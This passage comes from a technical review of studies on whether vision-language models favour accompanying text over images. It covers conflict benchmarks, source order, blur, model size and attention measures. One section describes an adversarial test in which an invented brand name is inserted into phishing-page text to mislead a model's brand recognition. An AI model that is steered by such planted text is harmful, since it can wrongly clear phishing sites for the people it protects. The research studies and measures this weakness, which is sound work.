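
Instruction training makes it even harder to link the behaviour to the training data. In another appendix, Qu and colleagues gave two instruction-trained models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the photograph and the article and asked for a news caption. On GoodNews they scored 16.21 and 17.50, about as low as the image-only model of Kalarani and colleagues. After fine-tuning on news captions, they scored 73.52 and 78.03. The models evidently did not imitate journalists' captions before fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence against a strong tendency left over from earlier training, because a plain description and a long summary of the article would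 both score poorly.

Instruction training could also create the habit. Kalarani and colleagues trained their model on 1.1 million news photographs, each with the request "What does the image describe based on the text" followed by the article. The correct answer was the journalist's caption. Such examples teach a model to answer a question about an image with facts from the article. Whether commercial models were trained on similar examples is unknown.

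### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would train two copies of one model on the same pictures and documents, one to write captions and the other to write descriptions. A third copy would learn to write captions without receiving the documents, which would separate the effect of caption style from the effect of copying. All three copies would then go through the same instruction training. Before and after that training, the experimenters would ask each copy to describe pictures on pages whose text agrees with them, and count how often the output fails to describe the picture.

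If caption data causes the failure, the copy trained on captions with documents should summarise most often, and instruction training should not remove the difference. If instruction training does remove it, the fourth premise is wrong and caption data cannot explain the failure in finished models. If the copy trained on descriptions with documents summarises just as often, the cause must be something other than captions.

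Concadia could supply the texts for a small version of the experiment. *Characterizing Image Accessibility on Wikipedia across Languages* (2023) identifies another possible control, the general summary stored with an image on Wikimedia, which is not written for a particular article. Concadia is large enough to fine-tune an existing model but not to train a modern one from scratch. An existing model would already have learned from other captions, so finding no difference would be less informative than finding one. Concadia also includes only one paragraph of context per image, so the experimenters would have to retrieve the full articles to reproduce the conditions under which GPT-4V summarised.

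## Experiments in which the text contradicts the picture

Researchers have studied text preference much more than the effects of caption data. To test text preference, they ask a model a question to which a text and a picture give different answers.

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used this design on a large scale, testing ten models on 5,500 questions from four tasks. A thousand questions were about everyday photographs (from the VQAv2 dataset), a thousand about scanned documents (DocVQA) and a thousand about maths problems with a figure (MathVista). In the other 2,500, the model had to name the brand a web page belongs to.

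They asked each question with the image alone, then three more times with a different text added each time. A matching text supports the right answer, a corrupted text is just as relevant but supports a wrong one, and an irrelevant text has nothing to do with the picture or the question. For example, one photograph shows a pizza, and the question is which green vegetable is on it. The matching text mentions slices of green pepper, the corrupted text mentions broccoli florets, and the irrelevant text is a Wikipedia passage on the schooling of a Kentucky politician.

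GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted texts for the photographs, documents and maths problems. To check them, Deng and colleagues had models answer from the text alone. On the photograph questions, GPT-4o got 90.07% right from the matching texts and 17.59% from the corrupted ones, so the corrupted texts were misleading. Any preference for the text arose even though the prompt warned the model that the text might contain errors.

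### The text preference ratio

For each item, the model gives one answer from the image alone, one from the text alone and one from both together. Deng and colleagues keep only the items on which the image-only and text-only answers differ, because otherwise the joint answer can't show which source the model followed. Among these items, $p_{\text{txt}}$ is the share in which the joint answer equals the text-only answer, and $p_{\text{img}}$ is the share in which it equals the image-only answer. The text preference ratio is

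$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

Suppose 100 items qualify, and the model gives the text-only answer on 60, the image-only answer on 20 and some other answer on 20. The ratio is 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%, although the model followed the text on only 60% of the items. A model can therefore have a low ratio and still do badly if it often gives other answers.

The ratio also does not depend on which answer is correct. When the text matches the picture, a high ratio may even be a good sign, because the model can use the text to correct a misreading of the picture.

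### Results with corrupted text

These are the results for six of the ten models on the photograph questions:

| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45% | 28.69% | 85.52% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.33% | 49.29% | 59.40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.82% | 51.55% | 52.42% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51% | 50.79% | 29.22% |
| GPT-4o | 78.39% | 70.75% | 27.09% |
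| Claude Sonnet | 66.88% | 68.17% | 9.58% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a later version of LLaVA, lost almost two thirds of its accuracy when the text contradicted the picture. Matching text raised its score to 92.32%, and irrelevant text left it at 79.43%, so the model followed text that answered the question, whether right or wrong, but not irrelevant text. GPT-4o lost about eight points, and Claude Sonnet lost none.

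Qwen2-VL-7B shows why the ratio should be read alongside accuracy. Its ratio is close to GPT-4o's, but its accuracy fell by 35 points. Many of its answers probably matched neither of its single-source answers, so the ratio excluded them. Some of the excluded answers may have been the text's answer in slightly different words.

The same model can also have very different ratios on different tasks. GPT-4o's ratio was 48.98% on the maths problems and 17.96% on the documents, while Claude Sonnet's was 29.14% and 3.21%. Both models scored below 60% on the maths problems from the figure alone, but at least 85% on the documents without added text. Even the strongest models in the experiment seem to have relied on the text when they had trouble with the picture.

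All ten models date from around 2024, and newer generations have replaced them. Deng and colleagues don't give exact versions for the commercial models, but they cite the Claude 3 model card. Their phrase "blind faith in text" therefore mostly describes small open models of that time, and it was a poor description of Claude Sonnet even then.

### Page text against a screenshot

The brand-recognition task is closest to what Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel tried, because the model receives a web page's own text and a picture. The pages are phishing sites, which imitate the sites of well-known companies. A security tool that recognises the imitated brand can compare the page's address with the company's real address.

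Deng and colleagues gave the model a screenshot of the page and the text from its HTML, with all tags removed and everything after 5,000 characters cut off. In the prompt, they described the screenshot as the primary information and the text as an additional reference, and they warned of "noise or adversarial attacks" in the text.

In one condition, an invented brand name was added to the page's text to mislead the model. In the published example, the screenshot shows a login form for a document under Adobe's name. The misleading text begins with "The official webpage of MobrisPremier", written twice, followed by the page's real text, which still names Adobe. In another condition, random sentences from Wikipedia replaced the page's text.

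| Model | Screenshot alone | With real page text | With invented brand added | With Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 87.44% | 87.32% | 41.44% | 60.88% |
| Phi3.5 | 84.40% | 83.84% | 60.68% | 16.44% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.68% | 88.92% | 86.48% | 70.16% |
| GPT-4o | 88.68% | 89.48% | 89.76% | 89.16% |
| Claude Sonnet | 90.20% | 90.56% | 90.24% | 90.24% |

Adding a sentence with an invented brand name to the page text cut Molmo-7B-D's accuracy by more than half but did not reduce that of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet. Deng and colleagues suggest that the commercial models could use the page text without being misled by the added sentence. The sentence was not very subtle, since the invented name contradicted both the screenshot and the rest of the text.

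The Wikipedia column is more relevant to the summarising failure because the text there does not contradict the page. Phi3.5, a small open model from Microsoft, still fell to 16.44%, far below its score with the invented brand. The same kind of text had lowered its score on the photograph questions by less than one point.

The prompt may explain the difference. In the brand task, it introduced the text as possible HTML from the page and required a brand name even if the model was unsure. A model that looked for the brand mainly in the text could still find the real name when it appeared next to the invented one, but a Wikipedia passage didn't contain the real name. So text can keep a model from using the picture even without contradicting it, at least if the model is weak.

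These results support only limited conclusions. A screenshot repeats much of the page's text and often shows the brand's name, so the task mostly compares text inside a picture with text beside it. A model can do well without being able to describe a photograph. The real page text made almost no difference to accuracy, but this doesn't show which source the models used, because the screenshot and the text named the same brand.

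### Newer models and other tests

Later results are more mixed. Pan and colleagues mainly wanted to control which source a model follows, but they first measured what four open models do without intervention. The results depended heavily on which of several sets of contradictory items they used.

*Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces MC², a dataset of 2,000 items built from photographs of everyday scenes. For each item, a language model wrote a text that fits the scene in general but supports a different answer to the question than the photograph does. In one item, the picture shows a dark-haired person running, while the text describes him standing at the edge of a soccer field with a clipboard. Zhang and colleagues used weak models to filter out items that were hard to answer from either source, and three people checked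 each remaining item.

Pan and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.40% of the MC² questions correctly from the picture alone. When they added the contradicting text, it gave the picture's answer on 47.25% of the items and the text's answer on 42.20%. The other three models followed the text more often, giving its answer on 55% to 57% of the items and the picture's on 30% to 33%.

They ran the same four models on three more sets:

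- MMCD has 5,600 items with simple coloured shapes. A caption might say that a star is green when the picture shows it in another colour.
- CLASH pairs photographs with one-sentence captions in which a single detail is wrong. A caption might mention a basket of fruit on a bathroom counter when the basket contains flowers.
- CorrelationQA turns the roles around, so that the text is right and the picture is a lure. The text might describe a giraffe without naming it, next to a picture of a zebra, with the question "What is it?"

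The table gives the percentage of items on which each model gave the picture's answer.

| Model | MMCD | CLASH | MC² | CorrelationQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.07% | 66.72% | 47.25% | 20.11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.88% | 51.20% | 32.70% | 21.70% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 97.64% | 45.69% | 33.45% | 17.82% |
| InternVL3-8B | 36.84% | 62.14% | 30.10% | 17.78% |

On the coloured shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B nearly always followed the picture and its predecessor Qwen2.5-VL-7B nearly always followed the caption, but on MC² the two are only 15 points apart. LLaVA-OneVision-7B followed the picture more than any other model on the shapes and less than any other on CLASH. These results make it hard to rank the models by text preference, or even to say which of them have one.

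All four models followed the picture more often on CLASH than on MC². The texts in MC² are longer and more detailed, which may make them more persuasive, but the two sets also use different questions and pictures. The low figures on CorrelationQA are not a concern, because the text there contains the right answer.

### Effects of the answer format

The result can change with the answer format, even on the same items. Zhang and colleagues gave the model two options, one from the text and one from the picture, then repeated each question with the options reversed. They discarded an item if the model did not choose the same answer both times. Most models favoured the text here too. LLaVA-1.5-7B chose the picture's answer in only 13.4% of the remaining cases.

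When Zhang and colleagues had models choose between two answers, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 leaned towards the picture. On a sample of 100 items, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the picture's answer 56.3% of the time. In Pan and colleagues' short-answer version, the same model gave the picture's answer about 37% of the time (32.70 out of 87.95, leaving out answers that matched neither source). Choosing between two options is easier than producing an answer. With only one source to go on, every model that Zhang and colleagues tested was right more than 95% of the time, compared with 82% to 88% in the short-answer version. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the format may not fully explain the difference.

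It also matters whether the model may say that the sources disagree. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) gave models four options: the picture's answer, the caption's answer, an answer from neither, and a statement that the information conflicts. On the 1,289 items that human annotators had accepted, GPT-5 chose the last option 86.78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.48%. GPT-5 also pointed out the conflict on 81.16% of the items when it had no options to choose from, so it did not depend on seeing conflict listed as an option. A test that forces such a model to choose between the picture and the caption cannot measure this ability.

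When GPT-5 chose between the caption and the picture, it gave the caption's answer about ten times as often as the picture's (10.71% of all items against 1.09%). Some preference for text may therefore remain in strong models, although it affects few answers.

Most open models rarely reported the conflict. Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 7.13% of the items, but it chose the picture's answer on 76.95% and the caption's on only 14.19%. Qwen2-VL-7B, which is two generations older, chose the picture's answer on 45.39% and the caption's on 41.58%. In this family, at least, newer models follow the picture more often.

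There is less evidence on the commercial models of 2026. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026), a study of what happens when one source becomes harder to read, included GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash. GPT-5.6-Luna's reliance on each source also varied with the task. It reacted more to damage to the text when two arithmetic problems conflicted, and more to damage to the picture when a chart conflicted with a written report.

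### Strong evidence or a preference for text?

A model can follow the text more often than the picture without giving text any special weight. In most of these tests, the text states an answer outright, while the model has to work one out from the picture. A person who trusted both sources equally might also choose the clearer one.

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tried to separate the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. They tested four newer open models on 2,765 items, 2,000 of which used the contradicting texts that Deng and colleagues had made for photographs and documents.

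For each item, they measured how strongly the model favoured the text's answer over the picture's. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it is positive when the model favours the text's answer and negative when it favours the picture's. They took it with the question alone, with the text added, with the picture added, and with both. The score for the question alone, $\pi_0$, is the model's leaning before it has any evidence. Subtracting $\pi_0$ from the text-only score gives the evidence from the text, $e_T$, and the evidence from the picture, $e_V$, follows in the same way. They then predicted the score with both sources present:

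$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ measure how much of each source's evidence reaches the final answer. Barua and colleagues fitted them separately for each model and set of items. If $\beta_T$ is larger than $\beta_V$, the model gives evidence from the text more weight than equally strong evidence from the picture.

They fitted the weights on items with at most one damaged source, then tested the formula on new items with both sources damaged. It explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in Gemma 3. A rule that the model follows whichever source makes it more confident did much worse. The models therefore seem to blend the two sources, even though their final answer names only one.

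With undamaged inputs, the text's evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the picture's, for every model and every set. This was often enough to decide the answer. On a set of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 0.675 times the weight it gave pictures, but the text's evidence was 2.88 times as strong:

$$0.675 \times 2.88 \approx 1.94$$

The text thus contributed almost twice as much as the picture, and the model leaned towards the text even though it gave pictures more weight. On the documents, where the text's evidence was only 1.44 times as strong as the picture's, the two contributed about equally.

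This weakens the case for text preference as a cause of the summarising failure. If models follow these texts mainly because the texts contain such a plain answer to the question, the effect should shrink with an ordinary news article, which provides little evidence on such questions. A model asked about a news photograph should then rely mostly on the picture.

However, the account does not extend to requests for a description, because the formula compares two candidate answers, which an open-ended description does not provide. Barua and colleagues note that their scores do not directly measure what models write in open-ended answers.

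### Short answers leave no room for a summary

In tests where the text contradicts the picture, models answer with a word, a phrase, a number or a choice between options. Pan and colleagues ended their standard prompt with an instruction to give a short answer, and Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on MC² averaged about three tokens, which is too few to summarise an article.

If a model produced a summary, the scoring would not identify it as one. Deng and colleagues would normally count it as an "other" answer, which their ratio excludes. Zhang and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues also exclude responses that match neither the image nor the text. Pan and colleagues accept a longer response if it contains the expected words, so they would count a summary that included the text's answer as an ordinary text answer.

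Models can summarise the surrounding text instead of describing the image even when the two don't contradict each other, so text that agrees with the picture is a closer comparison. Some experiments include such text, and it usually helps. On MC², it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 85.40% to 94.50%.

That score is higher than the model reached with the picture alone, so the text clearly contributed, but the score can't show how much the model used the picture on any given item. If the text says a man is running and the picture shows him running, "running" is correct whichever source the model used. A model could answer many such items without using the picture and lose no points.

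## Effects of order, relevance and format on which source the model follows

The same model can favour the text on one set of questions and the picture on another, so text preference may not be a fixed trait of a model. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested this by keeping the information the same and changing only its format. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a passage either as ordinary text or as an image of the same words in black on white.

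### The same passage as text and as an image

To establish the model's existing answer, Lee and colleagues asked each question five times without a passage and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer, taken from one of two datasets. Language models wrote the passages in ConflictQA, and NQ-SWAP contains real passages with the answer replaced by another name.

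Each model answered three times, and Lee and colleagues counted it as following the passage only if all three answers matched the passage's answer. With $F_I$ as the share of image passages a model followed and $F_T$ as the share of text passages, their image-over-text gap is

$$G = \frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T} \times 100$$

The gap ranges from −100 to 100 and is positive if the model followed the passage more often as an image than as text. It is not a difference in percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of +42.86 on ConflictQA, where the plain difference was 32 percentage points. These two figures imply that the model followed about 53% of the passages as images and 21% as text.

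The gap was positive for nine of the 13 models on each dataset, but most of these gaps were small. On ConflictQA, GPT-5.4 had a gap of +15.29, and all eight open models outside the LLaVA family were within five points of zero. The two LLaVA models followed the text more, with gaps of −9.17 and −5.34 on ConflictQA and −34.17 and −9.75 on NQ-SWAP. GPT-4o leaned towards the image on ConflictQA (+9.75) and towards the text on NQ-SWAP (−14.74).

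Claude and the open models may differ partly because of how often they followed passages at all. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed about 89% of the ConflictQA passages when they were shown as images and 82% when they were given as text, which left little room for a large gap between the two formats. Claude kept to its own knowledge much more often, so the format could make more difference.

When Lee and colleagues asked three of the open models to transcribe the images, the transcriptions matched the originals almost perfectly, so poor reading does not explain these results. Printing the whole passage in red or on a yellow background changed little, but highlighting only the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect. Emphasis within an image can therefore influence which source a model follows.

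How a model divides an image also seems to affect which source it follows. Lee and colleagues altered Qwen2.5-VL's input images to imitate LLaVA's method, which divides a picture into views of 336 × 336 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL's gap on NQ-SWAP fell from +9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's −34.92, although the model was unchanged. The opposite change moved LLaVA's gap only to −30.91. They report no transcription test with the altered images, which may simply have been harder for Qwen2.5-VL to read.

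In a separate test, models received ten passages, only one of which answered the question. Supplying that passage as an image and the other nine as text often improved the answers. When the useful passage was in the middle, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for overlap with the reference answer by 6.59 points. The reason may be that a single image stands out among many texts, but the test had only 170 questions.

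The main limitation for image descriptions is that Lee and colleagues tested images of text rather than photographs. An image of a passage states an answer in words, whereas a photograph has to be interpreted, so the image preference they found does not mean that a model would favour a news photograph over its article. Their results are more relevant to builders who want to send a screenshot of a page instead of its HTML. The words in the screenshot could influence the model as much as the same words in HTML, and in Claude's case perhaps more.

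### The order of text and image

Lee and colleagues also gave each model two passages, one as text and the other as an image, followed by the question. Each passage supported a different wrong answer. Each appeared as text in one run and as an image in another, so that a more persuasive passage would not skew the comparison between the two formats.

On ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured whichever source came second, by a similar margin in both orders. With the image first, it gave the image's answer on about 13% of the items and the text's on 73%. With the text first, these figures were about 74% and 11%. The gap was −68.98 with the image first and +73.82 with the text first.

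| Model | Gap, image first | Gap, text first | Items on which the preference flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79.41 | +84.62 | 4.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.80 | +63.37 | 16.10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.98 | +73.82 | 60.03% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −19.37 | +65.61 | 33.33% |
| InternVL3-8B | −93.03 | +58.77 | 66.55% |
| InternVL3-38B | −21.32 | +84.87 | 39.07% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.64 | −85.65 | 0.89% |
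| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −95.45 | −94.86 | 0.00% |

On ConflictQA, eight of the 13 models switched which source they favoured when the order of the sources changed. Seven were open models, which all followed whichever source came last, next to the question. The eighth, GPT-4o, slightly favoured whichever source came first.

On NQ-SWAP, six models changed sign, and most gaps were smaller. The two passages in an NQ-SWAP pair are nearly identical apart from the answer, while those in ConflictQA are completely different texts. Lee and colleagues suggest that the form of the evidence matters more when the sources differ more in content. (Their two published results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NQ-SWAP with the image first have opposite signs, so the true count may be seven.)

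They conclude that modality preference is an artefact of the testing method, not a fixed property of the model. This is fair for most of their models but goes too far for some. The LLaVA models followed the text in every condition on both datasets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image in every condition. Even so, Claude's preference affected only a minority of its ConflictQA answers. It consistently gave one of the two passages' answers on about 43% of items with the image first and 33% with the text first.

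Deng and colleagues found the opposite effect of order in Phi3.5. It followed the text more often when the text came before the image, whether the text was matching, corrupted or irrelevant. They suggest that whatever comes first may strongly influence the model's preference, and that the model may have inherited this tendency from the language model it was built on.

The two findings can both be right, because the experiments used different models and different material. Deng and colleagues tested Phi3.5 on everyday photographs, while Lee and colleagues used images of passages. Both effects also have plausible mechanisms. If the text comes first, the visual tokens can attend to it as they pass through the language model, which might bias how the model interprets the picture. But the source closest to the question may have an advantage because the model processed it most recently. Which effect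 is stronger could vary between models. This explanation is speculative, and testing it would require running photographs and images of passages through the same models in both orders.

### What vendors advise

Google has given developers conflicting advice on whether the image or the text prompt should come first. The September 2026 version of its guide to prompting with files still recommended putting a single image before the text prompt because Gemini "might perform better" that way. But a July 2026 version of its guide to image understanding recommended putting the text prompt first.

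Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, says that Claude works best when images come before text but still performs well with other orders. OpenAI's October 2026 guide gives no advice on order. The sample code in an earlier version, *Images and vision*, puts the question before the image, but that is only an example.

None of these guides includes measurements to support the advice, and they seem to be mainly about where to put the picture relative to the instruction. Google's "text prompt" is the instruction, such as a request for a caption, and Anthropic likens putting images first to putting long documents before a query. Someone describing a web image also has to place the page text, and the advice leaves open whether it should go before the picture or between the picture and the instruction.

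The order in which a developer places the picture, article and instruction could matter a great deal for some models. If the picture comes first, then a long article, then the instruction, the article is next to the instruction. Most of the open models that Lee and colleagues tested followed the text in this arrangement. Putting the article first and the picture second would favour the picture in those models, but the result for Phi3.5 suggests that this may not work for every model.

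Anthropic's advice is therefore a reasonable starting point for Claude, but no order is safe for every model. It makes sense to try both orders on the same pages, using the finished tool's model and prompt, and to repeat the comparison after changing models. Counting how many outputs describe the picture at all would also be useful, since none of these experiments measured how order affects summarising.

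### How relevant the text is

Text distracts a model more when it appears to be about the question. Deng and colleagues showed this with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. They used each question about a photograph as the query and gave the model passages of different ranks. Even the top passage was unrelated to the photograph, so it could not help.

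Text preference rose with the passage's rank. Molmo-7B-D's text preference ratio was above 10% with the top-ranked passages, far below the 59.40% it reached with texts written to support a wrong answer. So a passage on the same topic can distract a model somewhat, but one that answers the question has a much greater effect. The wording of the prompt may also matter, as it perhaps did when random Wikipedia text lowered Phi3.5's accuracy in the brand-recognition task.

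The text around a photograph is nearly always on the same topic as the photograph, so it distracts models more than unrelated text would. A request for a description may add to the problem because it doesn't specify a fact to look for, so almost anything in the article could seem relevant.

### Certainty and image quality

Models also tend to follow the source that makes them more certain. Deng and colleagues measured certainty by the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that the model gave to the $n$ tokens of its own answer:

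$$\tilde{P} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

The exponent prevents longer answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the certainty is √0.36 = 0.6.

The researchers calculated the models' certainty once with only the picture and once with only the text, then sorted the items into three levels of certainty for each source. When certainty was high for the text and low for the picture, models mostly gave the text's answer. When it was high for the picture and low for the text, they mostly gave the picture's answer. When both were low, they often gave an answer that matched neither source. This fits Barua and colleagues' finding that models blend the two sources according to the strength of each source's evidence. But sorting items by certainty cannot prove that certainty causes the preference, since the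 items may differ in other ways.

Pan and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed only the quality of the picture. They blurred the photographs in MC², the set of everyday scenes with contradicting texts, and tested Qwen3-VL-8B at three levels of blur.

| Qwen3-VL-8B on MC² | Original | Blur 1 | Blur 2 | Blur 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the picture alone | 85.40% | 84.10% | 77.35% | 65.10% |
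| Picture's answer, with contradicting text | 47.25% | 40.00% | 14.10% | 3.20% |
| Text's answer, with contradicting text | 42.20% | 49.25% | 73.95% | 84.65% |

At the strongest blur, the model could still answer 65.10% of the questions from the picture alone. With the contradicting text added, it gave the picture's answer on only 3.20%. So on at least 61.9% of the items, the model could answer correctly from the blurred picture but did not when the text disagreed. Evidently, a moderate loss of image quality is enough to make the model follow the text when the text offers a clear alternative, even if the picture is still readable.

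Web images are often small or heavily compressed, which could make a model rely more on the page text. Sending a thumbnail instead of the full-size picture may have the same effect. Google already advises developers to use clear images, and the results for Qwen3-VL-8B give another reason to do so when there is text alongside. It is unknown whether a blurred picture also makes a model more likely to summarise an article, but a test of the summarising failure could easily check this.

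### The size of the language model

A larger language model helps, but not by much. Deng and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA-NeXT, with about 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On the photograph questions with corrupted text, the text preference ratio fell from 85.52% to 74.43% to 67.56% as model size increased. Accuracy rose from 28.69% to 42.87%, still about half the largest version's accuracy with the picture alone.

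The smallest version followed corrupted text about as often as matching text. The middle version followed corrupted text about 12 points less often, but the largest was no better at distinguishing the two. The benefit of size also varied with the task. The ratio fell five points on scanned documents and 36 points on brand recognition between the smallest and largest versions.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that greater size can also make a model less sensitive to order. On ConflictQA, reversing the order flipped the preference of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 60.03% of the items and that of the 32-billion-parameter version on 33.33%. For InternVL3, the share fell from 66.55% in the smaller model to 39.07% in the larger one. On NQ-SWAP, however, the larger Qwen model was hardly more stable than the smaller one, and the larger InternVL model was slightly less stable.

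### Models that also take audio

Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, tested ten models that accept text, images and audio, and found that most favoured the image. They use "text-dominance" to mean a preference for text in a model's answers, not in its attention. Each of their 1,000 items combined a sentence, a picture and a sound from three different categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments. The model chose which of three options, each matching one source, best described what the item was "mainly about".

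Eight of the ten models followed the picture on more than half the items, when equal treatment would give each source a third. Gemini 3 Flash followed it on 82% of the items. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it on 72% and the text on only 7%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, slightly favoured the text, following it on 52% each. All ten followed the sound on less than 21%.

These results are good evidence against a general rule that models favour text, but the conditions were very different from those on a web page. The text was a single short sentence, such as "the bird is squawking", which gave no more information than the label of the picture or sound. It had none of the detail that might make an article more influential. The question also had no correct answer, because the picture was no better a guide than the sentence to what the example was about.

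Yan and colleagues contrast their models with older vision-language models, which they describe as dominated by text. That description comes from earlier studies that used different questions and much longer texts, so the difference could be due to the tests as much as to the models. Running older models on the same 1,000 items would help to separate the two explanations.

Their results depended on the set-up. When they removed the sound and left only a contradictory sentence and picture, all ten models favoured the picture, including the two that had favoured the text. Qwen3-Omni's preference also reversed in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where its gap on ConflictQA went from −38.24 with the image first to +79.25 with the text first. A developer testing whether this model prefers text would get different answers depending on the order of the inputs and whether they included sound.

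## Attention and other measurements inside the model

A model's answers show which source it followed but not why. To find out why, some researchers have measured attention weights inside models or altered single components to see whether the answer changes. Attention weights are easy to collect but are weak evidence of what a model uses. Altering components gives stronger evidence, although none of the published experiments seems to involve asking a model to describe a picture on a web page.

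### The Modality Dominance Index

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, proposed a simple measure of text dominance. While the model writes its answer, they record how much attention each new token gives to every input token, and they average these weights over all the attention heads in a few chosen layers. With $A_T$ and $A_I$ as the total attention on text and image tokens, and $|T|$ and $|I|$ as the numbers of those tokens, their Modality Dominance Index is

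$$D = \frac{A_T / |T|}{A_I / |I|}$$

At an index of 1, the average text token gets as much attention as the average image token. At an index of 10, it gets ten times as much. The text's share of all attention also depends on how many tokens of each kind there are:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{D\,|T|}{D\,|T| + |I|}$$

If a web page has 2,000 text tokens and a picture of 500 tokens, then at an index of 1 the text gets 2,000 / 2,500 = 80% of the attention, because it has more tokens. At an index of 10, the text gets 20,000 / 20,500 = 97.6%, which leaves 2.4% for the picture.

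Wu and colleagues measured the index on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures. Its makers had filtered out questions that models could answer from the text alone.

| Model | First two layers | Middle two layers | Last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.84 | 54.96 | 26.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.33 | 92.21 | 24.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 8.07 | 15.63 |

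(They also tested Kimi-VL and give its index in the last layers as 28.39. The per-token averages in their appendix work out at about 2.8, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.)

Despite Qwen2.5-VL-7B's index of 33.10, image tokens still drew 54.4% of its input attention in the last two layers. The average question had about 119 text tokens and 3,584 image tokens, so an even split of attention between text and picture would already give an index of about 30. The high index therefore mostly reflects the number of image tokens. Text dominance is clearer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses only 576 tokens per picture and where text drew 71.6% of the attention in the last layers.

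### Why the index is hard to interpret

The text in these measurements was the exam question and its answer options. A model can't answer without reading them, so high attention to each of those tokens is unsurprising. The model may not give as much attention to each token of an article that merely surrounds a picture.

Some of the attention on text may not go to meaningful words. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) reports that text received more than 90% of the attention even when image tokens outnumbered text tokens. Most of it went to special tokens that carry no information, and little went to the question. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the picture with noise or removed it. Text can therefore receive a large share of the attention even when its content has little influence.

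Averages over layers can hide large differences too. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) measured attention per token while models worked from four examples, each with an image and text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text tokens got more attention in every layer. Gemma-3-12B alternated between layers that favoured text and layers that favoured images, so measuring only a few layers could be misleading about the whole model.

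Wu and colleagues also compared the index with how much the picture helped. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions into five groups by LLaVA-1.5-7B's index, then asked the questions again without the pictures. Removing the pictures raised accuracy from 15% to 20% in the group with the lowest index and lowered it from 30% to 10% in the group with the highest. They conclude that the model gives images the least attention on the questions where they help most.

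The same result supports a less worrying reading. If accuracy falls by 20 points without the picture, the model must have been using it, even though each image token got little attention. A few well-chosen image tokens may be enough. The groups may have been small, since the accuracies are round numbers. Wu and colleagues advise caution because the result comes from one model and one set of questions. They describe the index as a diagnostic statistic, not a causal measure of each source's importance.

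### Do redundant image tokens thin out attention?

Wu and colleagues attribute text dominance to dilution. Neighbouring patches of a picture often contain much the same information, such as more of the same sky, so a picture takes up many tokens that add little. Attention spreads thinly over these tokens but stays concentrated on the few words of a short question.

To test this, they repeated the non-text tokens five and ten times without changing the text. They did this with sound recordings, time series (measurements over time) and graphs (nodes joined by links), but not with pictures.

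| Input repeated | Index, original | Index, 5 times the tokens | Index, 10 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
| Time series | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |
| Graphs | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

The index rose every time, and for graphs it crossed from favouring the non-text tokens to favouring the text. This fits the dilution account, but part of the increase follows from how the index is calculated. Suppose one attention head attends only to the text and another only to the picture. When a researcher averages the two heads, the text and the picture each get half of the attention. If the picture then takes up ten times as many tokens, its half is spread across all of them, and the index rises tenfold even though the model still divides its attention evenly between text and picture.

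Something like this seems to have happened with the time series. The text's share of total attention, calculated from the token counts and other attention figures that Wu and colleagues publish, was 92% with the original input and about 88% with ten times the tokens. The index more than quadrupled while the text's share fell slightly. Repetition reduced the attention each time-series token received but did not move attention from the series to the text.

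Next, they removed 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping either the 10% that the vision encoder had marked as most important or a random 10%.

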